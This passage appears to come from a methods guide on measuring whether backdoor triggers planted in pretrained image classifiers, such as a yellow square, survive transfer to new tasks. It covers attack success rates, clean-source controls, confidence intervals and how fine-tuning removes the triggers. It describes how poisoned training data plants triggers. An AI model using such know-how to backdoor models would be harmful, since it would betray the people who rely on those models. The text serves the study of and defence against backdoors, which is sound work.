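The untargeted score suits transfer because it doesn't depend on which wrong class the model predicts. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a patch that pushes predictions toward one class from a patch that spreads errors over many. In the invented example, the untargeted ASR is 20.0% whether all 1,800 new errors are "frog" predictions or each of the ten classes receives 180 of them.

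The targeted score has the opposite weakness, because it can miss errors that are spread across many classes. If the errors were spread evenly, the patch would add only 180 / 9,000, or 2 percentage points, to the targeted ASR of any class. With 100 equal classes, it would add less than 0.2 points. An experimenter who looked only at targeted scores could conclude that the patch did almost nothing, even though it had turned a fifth of the model's correct answers into errors.

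The way a patch was planted doesn't reliably predict which class the classifier will assign to patched images. *CUBA* (2025) reports a test of a trigger that was meant to cause errors without favoring any class. Of 1,000 test images from one class, 890 were assigned to a single other class. An untargeted score would have counted these errors but not shown that nearly all of them fell in the same class.

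Li and colleagues measure the spread directly. They take all the patched images with true class $j$ and work out the share $P_i^{(j)}$ that the model assigns to each class $i$. They then calculate the entropy,

$$H(P^{(j)}) = -\sum_i P_i^{(j)} \ln P_i^{(j)},$$

and average it over the test images. The result is zero if all the images of each true class receive the same answer, and $\ln K$ if the answers are spread evenly over $K$ classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard backdoor trigger had a success rate of 100% and an entropy of 0. A trigger that they had planted with random labels had a success rate of 92.5% and an entropy of 2.25, close to the maximum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The success rates are similar, but the first trigger dictated the model's answer, while the second made it nearly random.

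Entropy can be misleading when the patch has a weak effect. A model that ignores the patch and classifies everything correctly also has an entropy of zero, so entropy means little without the ASR. Publishing the full table of true classes against predicted classes, with and without the patch, is probably more useful. Readers can then calculate the targeted score for any class, subtract its floor and see whether the errors are concentrated in particular classes. The untargeted ASR also requires the number of images that went from right to wrong when the patch was added, because the two tables don't show which images changed.

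### Sampling error for one model

An ASR is a share of a finite number of images, so it would come out slightly differently on another test set. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the usual approximation. For a share $p$ of $n$ images, the 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.20$ and $n = 9{,}000$, the square root is about 0.0042, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0083. The example's ASR is therefore 20.0%, plus or minus about 0.8 percentage points.

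For the untargeted score, $n$ is the number of images the model classified correctly without the patch, which can be much smaller than the test set. The aircraft dataset that Salman and colleagues used has 3,333 test images. An ASR of 20% would be uncertain by about 1.4 points either way if a model classified all of them correctly, and by about 1.9 points if it classified half of them correctly. Their food dataset has 25,250 test images, so the uncertainty could be as low as 0.5 points. The approximation is poor for very small counts, such as one error in 36 images.

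This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test images for one trained model, as the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explains. It doesn't cover variation between training runs. *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties* (2022) found that a formula of this kind underestimated the error when results came from several random seeds.

### Comparing scores from different tasks

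Two ASRs are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities. A bird classifier with an ASR of 40% has not necessarily inherited more than a car classifier with 20%, even if the confidence intervals are narrow. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attacks on language models. Its example is a medical study that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be useless.

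ASRs from different tasks may not be comparable, partly because the tasks can have different numbers of classes. The eleven tasks that Salman and colleagues use range from 10 classes to 500. If a patch removes all the useful information, so that the model guesses evenly among $K$ classes, the model will still be right $1/K$ of the time, and the ASR will be $(K-1)/K$, as Li and colleagues point out. The same total loss of information therefore gives an ASR of 50% with two classes, 90% with ten and 99.8% with 500.

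More classes may also make a model easier to disturb, since there are more wrong answers close to the right one. A patch that slightly changes the model's internal description of a bird might make it confuse one sparrow with another, but not a bird with a lorry. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared nine classifiers that had different numbers of classes but were meant to have similar accuracy on ordinary images. Those with more classes were less robust to small changes calculated to cause errors, even when the total number of training images was the same.

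Part of that result could arise because a model with more classes has more ways to be wrong. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) largely avoids this problem by measuring, for every model, whether a disturbance moved an image into or out of one particular class. The researchers merged some of the other classes and trained new models. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but models with four or two classes were considerably more robust, even when slightly less accurate on ordinary images. Both studies used disturbances calculated to cause errors, so they are only indirect evidence about a fixed yellow square. They suggest that the ASR could rise with the number of classes even if the source model passed on the same sensitivity.

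Differences in clean accuracy also make ASRs harder to compare between models. An ASR of 20% means that the patch turns correct predictions into wrong ones on 18 of every 100 test images if the model's clean accuracy is 90%, but on only 10 of every 100 if it is 50%. The images included in the calculation also differ between models. A weak model may get only the easiest images right, and these may be hard to disturb. It may also get many images right by a narrow margin, which would make them easy to disturb. There is no general rule for which effect is larger.

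Switching to accuracy doesn't solve this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses almost three times as much but is still more accurate on the harder set. The paper uses many other models to estimate the accuracy expected on the harder set from a model's ordinary accuracy, then measures how far the model is above or below that estimate. In a patch experiment, this would require a large collection of models for every new task.

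In real datasets, the number of classes and the clean accuracy often change together. After applying backdoor defences, Wu and colleagues measured the share of patched images classified as neither the attacker's class nor the correct one. This share was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by a 43-class traffic sign dataset, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class TinyImageNet. They attribute this order to the number of classes. That is plausible for the traffic signs, where the share was larger than on CIFAR-10 even though one of their standard networks had a higher clean accuracy (98.1% against 93.7%). On TinyImageNet, however, the same network's clean accuracy was only 57.8%, so many of the images in this share may have been ordinary mistakes.

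Uneven classes are a smaller problem, but they affect five of the eleven tasks in Salman and colleagues. For these, they report accuracy averaged over classes, so a class with few images counts as much as one with many. Their ASR formula gives every correctly classified image equal weight, so the common classes dominate it. The equation linking the ASR to the accuracy drop also fails with class-averaged accuracy. An experimenter could average the ASR over classes too, but the figures for individual classes may be very noisy. For example, the bird dataset Birdsnap, which they use, has 8,171 test images for 500 classes, or about 16 per class.

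Attack success rates are safest to compare between models that share the same classes and test images and have similar clean accuracy. This is one reason to build a clean-source control for each task.

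## Subtracting what the patch does by itself

A patch can cause errors even in a model that never saw it in training, so the experiment subtracts the attack success rate (ASR) of a clean-source control. This correction varies widely between patches and tasks.

### How a patch causes errors on its own

A patch may lower accuracy by covering something the model needs. Gu and colleagues trained an untampered model to distinguish US stop, speed-limit and warning signs, using images without yellow squares. A yellow square about the size of a sticky note near the bottom of each sign still lowered the model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.6% on speed-limit signs, but only from 91.0% to 87.2% on warning signs. A US speed-limit sign has its number in the lower half, so the square may have hidden part of it, although Gu and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

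A patch can also make an image unlike anything in the training data, and a network may respond erratically to such an image even when the object is fully visible. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, pretrained networks with six methods that don't use labels, then adapted each network to classify images from 100 ImageNet classes. When the pretraining images were clean, pasting a small multicoloured square at a random place in the test images lowered accuracy by about 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method. The square probably lowered accuracy both by covering parts of objects and by making the images unfamiliar, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone how much each effect contributed.

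A more troublesome possibility is that the patch acts as an adversarial pattern that happens to push the network's internal values towards a wrong class. A plain square is unlikely to do this strongly, but some patches do. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search of networks trained normally on clean data, which found patches that consistently caused misclassification although nobody had planted them. An experimenter who tries many patches on a finished model and keeps the one with the highest ASR runs a crude version of the same search.

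### The ASR difference

To separate these effects from inheritance, the experimenter tests both downstream models on every test image, with and without the patch. In symbols, the *ASR difference* is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}} = \mathrm{ASR}(C_{\text{patched}}, T) - \mathrm{ASR}(C_{\text{clean}}, T).$$

$C_{\text{patched}}$ is the downstream model with the patched source, $C_{\text{clean}}$ is its clean-source control, and $T$ adds the patch to a test image, as before. If the patch turns 26% of correct answers into errors for $C_{\text{patched}}$ and 11% for $C_{\text{clean}}$, the ASR difference is 15 percentage points.

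The subtraction works only if the patch by itself would have done the same damage in both models. That is a reasonable assumption if the experimenter built the models the same way and they are about equally accurate on unpatched images.

### Why a model trained from scratch is not enough

A control that takes less work would be a model trained only on the new task, with no source model. It would reveal errors the patch causes by covering part of the object, but it would also lack everything else the main model gains from pretraining, including shortcuts that were in the source images before anyone planted a patch.

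Salman and colleagues found shortcuts like this in ordinary ImageNet models. For example, a round yellow shape makes such a model more likely to predict "tennis ball". They adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, and overlaid a yellow circle on the test images. The adapted model's predictions shifted heavily towards one class, while those of a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were spread almost evenly across the classes. A chain-link pattern had a similar effect. Both shifts appeared with frozen features and with full fine-tuning.

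Some of a planted yellow square's effect might therefore come from ImageNet's images of tennis balls. Comparing the downstream model with one trained from scratch would wrongly attribute that part to the planting. In the clean-source comparison, both source models were trained on the same tennis ball images, so the effect of those images should largely cancel out.

The from-scratch model is still useful for measuring how much of a sensitivity came from pretraining of any kind. Salman and colleagues wanted to know this about the yellow circle, since they hadn't planted it. But the from-scratch model is often much less accurate, which makes its ASR harder to compare with the other models'.

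### The traffic signs worked through

Gu and colleagues collected all four measurements for their Swedish traffic-sign classifiers. The training data for their tampered US model included some signs with a yellow square and a randomly chosen wrong label. The model's accuracy on US signs fell from 86.4% without the square to 1.3% with it. For both this model and an untampered US model, they then kept the layers that extract features from the image and retrained the three layers after them on clean Swedish signs.

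| Source of the Swedish classifier | Accuracy without the square | Accuracy with the square | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered US model | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| Untampered US model | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |

The square by itself accounts for 2.5 of the 13.3 points, which leaves 10.8 attributable to planting. The control had to use Swedish signs. On US signs, the untampered model lost 8.0 points with the same square, and subtracting that would have left only 5.3.

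These are differences in accuracy, so the ASR difference could be somewhat larger or smaller. It would be about 14 points if adding the square never turned a wrong prediction into a correct one.

The control matters even more for individual kinds of sign. With the tampered source, accuracy fell by similar amounts on mandatory signs (22.3 points) and warning signs (22.6 points). The control's accuracy fell by 4.8 points on mandatory signs and 17.3 on warning signs, so planting accounts for 17.5 points of the drop on mandatory signs and 5.3 on warning signs.

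Gu and colleagues report one value for each measurement, without error bars. Even without the square, the classifier from the tampered source scored 13.7 points higher on mandatory signs than the other classifier (69.0% against 55.3%). There is no obvious reason why tampering would help a model recognise mandatory signs, so chance differences between training runs may be large here. The 10.8 points are good evidence that some sensitivity survived, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the figures for single classes are even less certain.

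The paper's abstract reports a larger drop of 25% for a different version of the model. Before transfer, Gu and colleagues amplified the inputs to groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. With 20-fold amplification, accuracy fell from 68.3% without the square to 45.1% with it, a drop of 23.2 points, or 20.7 after subtracting the control's 2.5. The 25% apparently comes from comparing 45.1% with the control's 70.2% on signs with the square, which mixes the effect of the square with the amplified model's lower accuracy on ordinary signs. Inheritance experiments don't amplify neurons, so 10.8 points is the relevant figure.

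### How large the baseline can be

Some studies of attacks on pretrained models report the control's score as the *ASR-Baseline*, or ASR-B. This is the share of patched test images that a downstream model with a clean source assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In one case from *BadEncoder* (2021), the baseline hardly matters. On a new task with ten classes, the score was 99.73% with the tampered source and 10.38%, about chance, with the clean one.

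Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, found much higher baselines. Masked image modelling pretrains a network to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without using labels. They added a small coloured patch to pretraining images of one class, then trained a classifier on the network's features. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 53.04% of patched test images went to the chosen class. That score overstates the inherited effect, because the baseline was 50.21% and planting added only 2.83 points. With another network design, the score was 26.58% and the baseline 28.29%, a difference of −1.71 points.

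The baselines may be high because Shen and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 224 pixels across. Enlarging a picture blurs it, so a sharp patch would stand out from anything the classifier had seen. They didn't test this explanation.

A high baseline also limits how large the difference can be. When Shen and colleagues put nine copies of the patch on each selected pretraining image, the scores were 98.89% on CIFAR-10 and 97.74% on STL10, another ten-class dataset. The baselines were 57.04% and 17.51%, so the differences were 41.9 and 80.2 points. The CIFAR-10 difference could not have exceeded 43 points, because the baseline model already sent 57% of patched images to the chosen class. The smaller difference therefore doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 model inherited half as much.

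One way to allow for this is to suppose that the patch alone sends a share $b$ of the images to the chosen class, and that inheritance redirects a share $h$ of the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = b + (1-b)\,h, \qquad h = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - b}{1 - b}.$$

This gives nearly identical values, $h = 0.974$ for CIFAR-10 and $0.973$ for STL10. The formula assumes that the patch alone affects the same images whether or not the source was patched, which nobody can check directly. That is a good reason to publish the control's ASR alongside the difference, so that readers can see how much room the control left for an increase.

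Differences can also be strongly negative. With another patch, the CIFAR-10 score was 0.00% against a baseline of 57.61%. Planting had apparently shifted the model's response to the patch sharply away from the chosen class. The targeted score doesn't show whether the model classified those images correctly or put them in other wrong classes, but an untargeted ASR would.

A low targeted baseline can also be misleading. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that a trigger scored about 10%, 1% and 0.5% on clean models with 10, 100 and 200 classes, which is close to chance. Depending on which images the count included, the models may have ignored the trigger, or the trigger may have reduced them to guessing.

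### When the trigger does nearly all the work

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) tested triggers from research on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Some attacks in this field design the trigger by optimisation. Wang and Zhao suspected that these triggers fool any model, including benign ones that nobody has tampered with. Code for one such attack, ADBA, was not available, so they wrote their own version and applied its trigger to benign models.

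On CIFAR-10, the trigger made a benign teacher assign 94.41% of images from other classes to the chosen class. The tampered teacher scored 97.64%, so tampering added only 3.2 points. Students that learned from the benign teacher scored between 85.36% and 97.04%. Without these benign models as controls, nearly all of the trigger's own effect would have been mistaken for a result of tampering.

The same method produced a harmless trigger on a set of 50 ImageNet classes, where the benign teacher scored 1.18% and the benign students between 0.77% and 1.36%. Wang and Zhao attribute this to the larger images. A baseline from one dataset therefore can't be used for another, even when the triggers are made in the same way.

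They also varied the strength of the triggers and measured how much each one raised a benign teacher's rate of predicting the chosen class. For a trigger based on a different attack, the increase was 14.41 points when each pixel value could change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, 69.68 points at a limit of 16, and 87.95 points at 24. When they weakened the ADBA trigger until it had no effect on the benign teacher, the tampered teacher scored only 8.09%. The attack seems to have depended on the trigger's own ability to mislead a model.

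A plain white square, 5 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image, raised the rate at which the benign teacher predicted the target class by only 0.59 points. After Wang and Zhao planted the square as a trigger, the tampered teacher's rate was 98.50%. The small effect on the benign teacher is reassuring for experiments that use plain patches, but it doesn't justify skipping the control. This rate counts only shifts towards one class, whereas the yellow square on US traffic signs lowered an untampered model's accuracy by 8 points, counting errors of any kind.

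### Repeating the training runs

With one patched-source model and one control, the experimenter can't tell how much of the ASR difference is due to chance. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports five training runs for each of four attacks on CIFAR-10. For three attacks, including a patch attack, the ASR varied by less than 0.5 points. For the fourth, which slightly warps the whole image, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The stable results came from models trained directly on tampered images, and a weaker effect inherited through transfer could well vary more.

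Each repetition should include training new source models. If the experimenter trains one patched and one clean source model and then adapts each of them five times, the spread in the results measures only how much the adaptation varies. The patched source model may have learned the patch unusually well by chance, which would affect all five models adapted from it.

It also helps to use the same random seed for both models in a pair, so that they begin with the same weights and see the images in the same order. The new last layers should share their starting weights too, because these can determine which class a patch leads to, as Zhang and colleagues found. Five invented pairs of runs might give these ASRs:

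| Pair | Patched source | Clean-source control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 12% | 12 points |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 13 points |
| 3 | 22% | 11% | 11 points |
| 4 | 29% | 15% | 14 points |
| 5 | 25% | 13% | 12 points |

For $n$ pairs with mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 for five pairs, larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With $\bar d = 12.4$ and $s_d = 1.14$, the interval is 12.4 ± 1.4 points. Treating the same numbers as two unrelated groups would widen the interval to about ±3.4 points, because seeds that gave a high ASR in one model also did so in the other.

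Real pairs may not match this closely. Two networks that start out identical can become very different if their training images differ even slightly. If the networks in each pair are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and makes the interval a little less reliable, but it takes no extra computing.

The error bars in Salman and colleagues' results show one standard deviation over five trials for each kind of source. A 95% interval for each mean would be about 1.24 times as long as those bars. An interval for the difference between the means has to be calculated from the paired results, or at least from both spreads combined.

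Research on attacks sometimes uses a simpler rule. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), which studies models that process computer code, reports the ASR of an untampered reference model and ranks only results more than one standard deviation above it. This filters out the clearest failures, but if scores were normally distributed, about one untampered run in six would still pass by chance.

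### Scoring both models on the same images

Each model's ASR is calculated only on images that the model classifies correctly without the patch, so the ASRs of the patched-source model and its control may cover partly different images. Scoring both models only on images that both classify correctly without the patch removes this difference.

Suppose both models correctly classify 8,600 of 10,000 test images. With the patch, 900 of these become errors only in the patched-source model and 260 only in the control. Images that become errors in both models cancel out, so the ASR difference is (900 − 260) / 8,600 = 7.4 points. If $p$ and $c$ are the two counts and $n$ is the number of shared images, the 95% interval is approximately

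$$\frac{p-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{p + c - \frac{(p-c)^2}{n}},$$

which comes to 7.4 points, plus or minus 0.8. This interval covers only the choice of test images for one pair of models. The interval over repeated runs is the more important one, and the experimenter can calculate it from the shared-image difference for each pair.

The shared images tend to be easier, so both ASRs may be lower than the ordinary ones. If the two models agree on only a small part of the test set, the result may not apply to the rest. Also publishing the number of shared images and the ordinary ASRs would let readers judge this.

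### Using several patches

Repeating the runs with one yellow square can measure that square's effect precisely, but another patch might behave differently. In one experiment, Saha and colleagues added a patch to a random 5% of the pretraining images, regardless of class, and repeated this with five multicoloured patches. They then trained classifiers on the frozen features and measured accuracy with and without the patch.

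| Patch | Drop with patched source | Drop with clean source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.4 points | 3.9 points | 14.5 points |
| 12 | 4.0 points | 3.9 points | 0.1 points |
| 14 | 6.9 points | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 4.0 points | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 18 | 5.3 points | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |

Saha and colleagues describe the average result as a 5-point decrease, but that figure compares the two kinds of model only on patched images. The models with a patched source were also 0.9 points less accurate without the patch, so adding the patch lowered their accuracy by an average of 4.0 points more than it lowered the other models' accuracy.

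Most of that average comes from patch 10. Without it, the average would be 1.4 points. An experimenter who tested only one patch could have found a large effect with patch 10 or almost none with patch 12. The clean-source drops are nearly the same for all five patches, so patch 10 was not unusually disruptive by itself. Either the network learned patch 10 differently or that training run was unusual, and we can't tell which with only one patched-source model per patch.

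If we treat the five patches as a random sample of possible patches, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −3.4 to 11.5 points. All five differences are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the size of the effect for a new patch is very hard to predict. Because the differences vary so much, it is better to report the result for each patch than a single average.

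The group of images that carries the patch can also matter. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) reports that its attack's success depended greatly on the classes involved, partly because a very large object can dominate an image even when the trigger is present. In another experiment, Saha and colleagues planted ten patches, each in a different class. With one pretraining method, the number of patched test images wrongly assigned to the planted class ranged from 289 to 3,682. Because the patch and the class changed together, the range doesn't show which was responsible. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to plant the same patch in several groups and several patches in the same group.

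Using several patches also lets the experimenter test each downstream model on a patch that was not planted in its source, such as blue squares when the source contained yellow ones, and vice versa. If planting yellow squares raises the ASR for both colours by the same amount, the source model has probably become more fragile in general, or sensitive to squares of any colour. A larger increase for yellow would show that the downstream model had inherited something specific to the planted patch.

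## Adapting the model and testing whether the sensitivity survives

Once the source models have passed their checks, the experimenter adapts each one to the new task and measures the ASR difference. How much sensitivity survives depends a good deal on which weights the adaptation is allowed to change. We can calculate this with simple algebra for a linear classifier, but deep networks are less predictable, so most of what we know about them comes from experiments.

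### What training leaves alone in a linear classifier

In the linear classifier described earlier, each training step adds a multiple of one new image to the weights. Suppose the source model's weights are $w_0$ and the new images are $x_1, \dots, x_n$. After any number of steps, the weights are

$$w = w_0 + \sum_i a_i x_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the sum of all the multiples of $x_i$ added along the way. Training on batches of images changes the numbers $a_i$ but not the form of the equation. The same goes for momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. A patch that adds $v$ to an image therefore changes its score by

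$$w^\top v = w_0^\top v + \sum_i a_i\, x_i^\top v.$$

If $v$ is at right angles to every new image, the sum is zero and only the source model's response remains.

Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first is positive for birds and negative for aeroplanes, and the second is 1 if there is a patch and 0 if there isn't. The source model has weights $(2, 3)$, and the new data are a bird $(1, 0)$ with label 1 and an aeroplane $(-1, 0)$ with label 0. With a step size of 0.5, a step on the bird changes the weights to $(2.06, 3)$, and a step on the aeroplane changes them to $(2.12, 3)$. The second weight stays the same because the second number is zero in both images. An aeroplane with a patch, $(-1, 1)$, scores $-2.12 + 3 = 0.88$, which is positive, so the model classifies it as a bird.

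Further training keeps raising the first weight, since a larger value always lowers the loss on these two images. When that weight reaches 4, the patched aeroplane scores $-4 + 3 = -1$ and is classified correctly, although the weight on the patch is still 3. A less distinct aeroplane, $(-0.5, 1)$, would score $+1$ and still be classified as a bird. The ASR can therefore fall while the response to the patch stays the same, because the evidence for the right answer has grown.

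Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, the patch's effect after $T$ steps is $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times its original size. Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet models with $\lambda = 0.0005$. At that value, 10,000 steps of size $\eta = 0.01$ would leave 95% of the effect, or about 61% with a common momentum setting that makes the steps in effect ten times as large. Training on the new data keeps rebuilding the weights that the new task needs, but not those that produce the patch's effect, so very long training would eventually remove that effect.

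A yellow square on a real photograph is not exactly at right angles to the new images, because the pixels it covers contain sky or grass in those images, so training can change part of the response. For a randomly chosen direction, the share of its squared length that training can reach is on average $n/d$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $d$ is the number of values in an image, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The smallest dataset in Salman and colleagues' collection has 2,040 training images of flowers, which would let training reach about 1.4% of the squared length, and the largest has 75,750 images of food, which would let it reach about 50%. Both figures are probably too low for a yellow square, because random cropping makes new versions of the images in every pass and photographs contain plain coloured areas far more often than random patterns.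 Where training can change the response, it may raise it as easily as lower it, since it is only fitting the new labels.

### Where the linear account stops

In frozen-feature transfer, the developer discards the old last layer, which removes any direct link between the yellow square and the label "beagle". Only the patch's effect on the features remains. Features are the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last one, and a ResNet-18 has 512 of them.

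Write $h(x)$ for the features of an image and $\delta(x) = h(T(x)) - h(x)$ for the change the patch makes to them. If the new layer has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, then class $k$ overtakes the correct class $y$ when

$$(w_k - w_y)^\top \delta(x) > (w_y - w_k)^\top h(x).$$

The left side is how much the patch raises the score of $k$ relative to that of the correct class $y$, and the right side is the lead $y$ had over $k$ before the patch was added. Training the new layer widens this lead on ordinary images. Because those images never contain the patch, a large left side does not increase the training loss.

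The argument about right angles mostly fails here, since a few thousand images will usually have features in all 512 directions. Training can therefore change the new layer's response to the patch, and how it changes depends on what the patch's features resemble. If they resemble a dog's, the new layer will respond to the patch as it would to something doglike. This may matter even in a task without dogs, because features that detect fur also help distinguish cats from frogs.

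Saha and colleagues observed this kind of resemblance in networks they had pretrained without labels. They put a patch on ImageNet's Rottweilers, then trained a new last layer on clean images from all 1,000 classes. The five classes with the most false positives among patched test images were all dog breeds, including the Doberman and the schipperke. In another test, closer to the yellow square on dogs, they patched a tenth of the images for each of ten kinds of cat. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were then cats, led by the Egyptian cat with 1,538 images. The network had apparently come to associate the patch with cats in general, and that association survived the training of a new last layer.

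Full fine-tuning can also change $\delta$ itself. The updates that improve a network's filters for birds also alter the filters that respond to yellow squares. But because no squares appear in the data, nothing in training consistently shrinks that response, and it is hard to predict from theory how much will remain.

### What survived on new tasks

Salman and colleagues adapted their ResNet-18 models from ImageNet to a range of public datasets. The ASR was consistently higher with the patched source than with the clean-source control, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning, but the gap was smaller with full fine-tuning. They published the results as charts without listing the values.

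The sensitivity doesn't seem to need a class for dogs, since many of the new tasks don't have one. That makes sense if the surviving effect is a disturbance of the features rather than a link to a label.

The evidence that the sensitivity survives is weaker for full fine-tuning than for frozen features. Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with several other standard network designs, using only CIFAR-10 as the new task. The sensitivity survived in all of them with frozen features, but with full fine-tuning they all resisted the patch more than ResNet-18, the design used for most of the results. Other networks will therefore probably keep less of the sensitivity after full fine-tuning than the main charts suggest. Salman and colleagues don't explain why ResNet-18 is different.

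They also used the same training settings for both methods. This makes the comparison simple, but settings that suit training a new last layer may not suit training a whole network. Experiments on defences show that the step size in particular can greatly affect how much of a patch's effect survives.

Salman and colleagues fixed the weights of their frozen networks but let the batch normalisation statistics adjust to the new images. Batch normalisation layers, which ResNets contain, subtract a running average from each internal value and divide by a running standard deviation. Letting these statistics adjust could strengthen the patch's effect. Suppose an internal value has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images and rises by 10 when there is a patch. If 1.2% of source images carry the patch, the standard deviation over all of them is about 1.48. On new data without patches it falls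 back to 1, so the network divides by a smaller number and the response to a patch grows by almost half. These numbers are invented and the real effect may be small, but an experimenter could easily check by running the transfer with and without the adjustment.

Few existing results are comparable with these. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, finds that researchers have studied the transfer of biases mostly in language models, and names Salman and colleagues as the exception in computer vision. The other measurements of how patches survive adaptation come mainly from work on attacks and defences, which usually uses false labels and targeted scores.

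### Why more patched images may not mean more transfer

When Salman and colleagues patched more of the dog images, the source model's ASR rose, but the downstream ASR showed no clear trend. This differs from what one would expect, which is that a source model that depends more on the patch passes on more of that dependence. Even a small share of patched images was enough for some sensitivity to transfer.

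They conclude that the strength of the correlation between the patch and the label doesn't affect the final model's sensitivity. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the planting rate changed only how often the network saw the patch, not how reliably the patch indicated a dog.

The last layer could explain the missing trend. The source model's ASR depends on how strongly the features respond to the patch and how much weight the last layer gives that response. If a higher planting rate mostly strengthens the last layer's link between the square and dogs, the source model will make more errors on patched images, but the developer then discards that layer.

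The features may also already respond about as strongly as they ever will at the lowest planting rates. Saha and colleagues did find a trend, in an experiment with far fewer patched images. They patched images of one class in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, pretrained a network on the subset without labels, and trained a new last layer on the frozen features. With about 65 patched images, the number of false positives was almost the same as with a clean source. It averaged 461 with about 650 patched images and 1,683 with all 1,300 images of the class. By comparison, 10% of ImageNet's dogs is about 14,000 images. The effect may grow while a network is still learning to detect the patch and then level off. But the two experiments differ in many other ways. In particular, Saha and colleagues' new task included the patched class, so they could count predictions of that class.

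Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) give a less obvious explanation in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They planted triggers with false labels in CIFAR-10, then retrained only the last layer on clean images from the same dataset. This reduced the targeted ASR to below 5% when at least 10% of the training images had carried the trigger, but the trigger mostly kept working when 5% or less had carried it. In plots of the features, triggered images formed a separate cluster at the high rate but mixed with images of the chosen class at a low one. A retrained last layer can therefore separate the trigger from the class only when the rate is high.

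If something similar happens with a yellow square on dogs, a higher planting rate would make the network respond more strongly to the square, but that response would be less like its response to a dog, so a new last layer would be less likely to use it. These two effects could roughly cancel. This is speculative, because Min and colleagues used false labels and kept the same task throughout, and such plots can distort the distances between clusters.

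Chance may also hide a modest trend. The new last layer starts from random weights, so the downstream ASR varies in a way the source ASR doesn't, and five trials may not be enough to average this out. Whatever the reason, an experimenter can't predict the downstream ASR from the source model's ASR and has to measure both.

### Putting the patch into the new data

In the experiments described so far, the new training data contained no patches. Salman and colleagues also tested whether a developer who knew about the patch could remove its effect by adding it to the new training images at random, equally often in every class. The patch then doesn't predict the class, so a model that responds to it will make avoidable errors in training. This removed the sensitivity with full fine-tuning but did not completely remove it when the features were frozen.

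The new layer trained on frozen features kept some of the sensitivity. If the patch added the same vector $\delta$ to the features of every image, the new layer could cancel it by making $w_k^\top \delta$ equal for all classes. The patch would then shift every class score by the same amount and leave the answer unchanged. This constraint uses only one of the 512 directions, so it should reduce accuracy very little. Since some sensitivity remained, the patch's effect probably varies from image to image, or the patch suppresses features that the new layer needs to recognise the object and can't recover from the earlier layers' output. The new layer may also have needed longer training.

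Full fine-tuning can solve the problem earlier in the network by weakening the filters that detect the square, so that they don't disturb later layers. But it works only if the developer already knows about the shortcut.

### How quickly full fine-tuning removes the effect

Security researchers have often tested fine-tuning because it is an obvious way to repair a tampered model. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) planted a patch with false labels in 10% of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned every layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The targeted ASR fell from a reported 0.945 to 0.378 after one pass through the new data, and was about 0.2 after 20 passes and 0.221 after 100. Most of the effect disappeared within the first 200 or so training steps, and the remainder hardly changed.

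They report these figures without a clean-source control, and with ten classes a model that ignored the patch could score around 0.1. That baseline probably doesn't account for all of the remaining ASR of 0.2, because the ASR fell to 0.096 within three passes when they repeatedly raised and lowered the step size during fine-tuning. This suggests ordinary fine-tuning had left about 12 percentage points of real sensitivity.

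Sha and colleagues studied the step size separately, by fine-tuning tampered models on clean data from their original task. At a step size of 0.0001, the attack success rate remained high after 100 passes. At 0.001 it declined gradually, and at 0.1 the trigger stopped working within a single pass, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. Depending on the step size, full fine-tuning can therefore leave the patch's effect intact, weaken it gradually, or remove it almost immediately. Anyone who reports how much of the effect survived should also report the step size and the number of steps.

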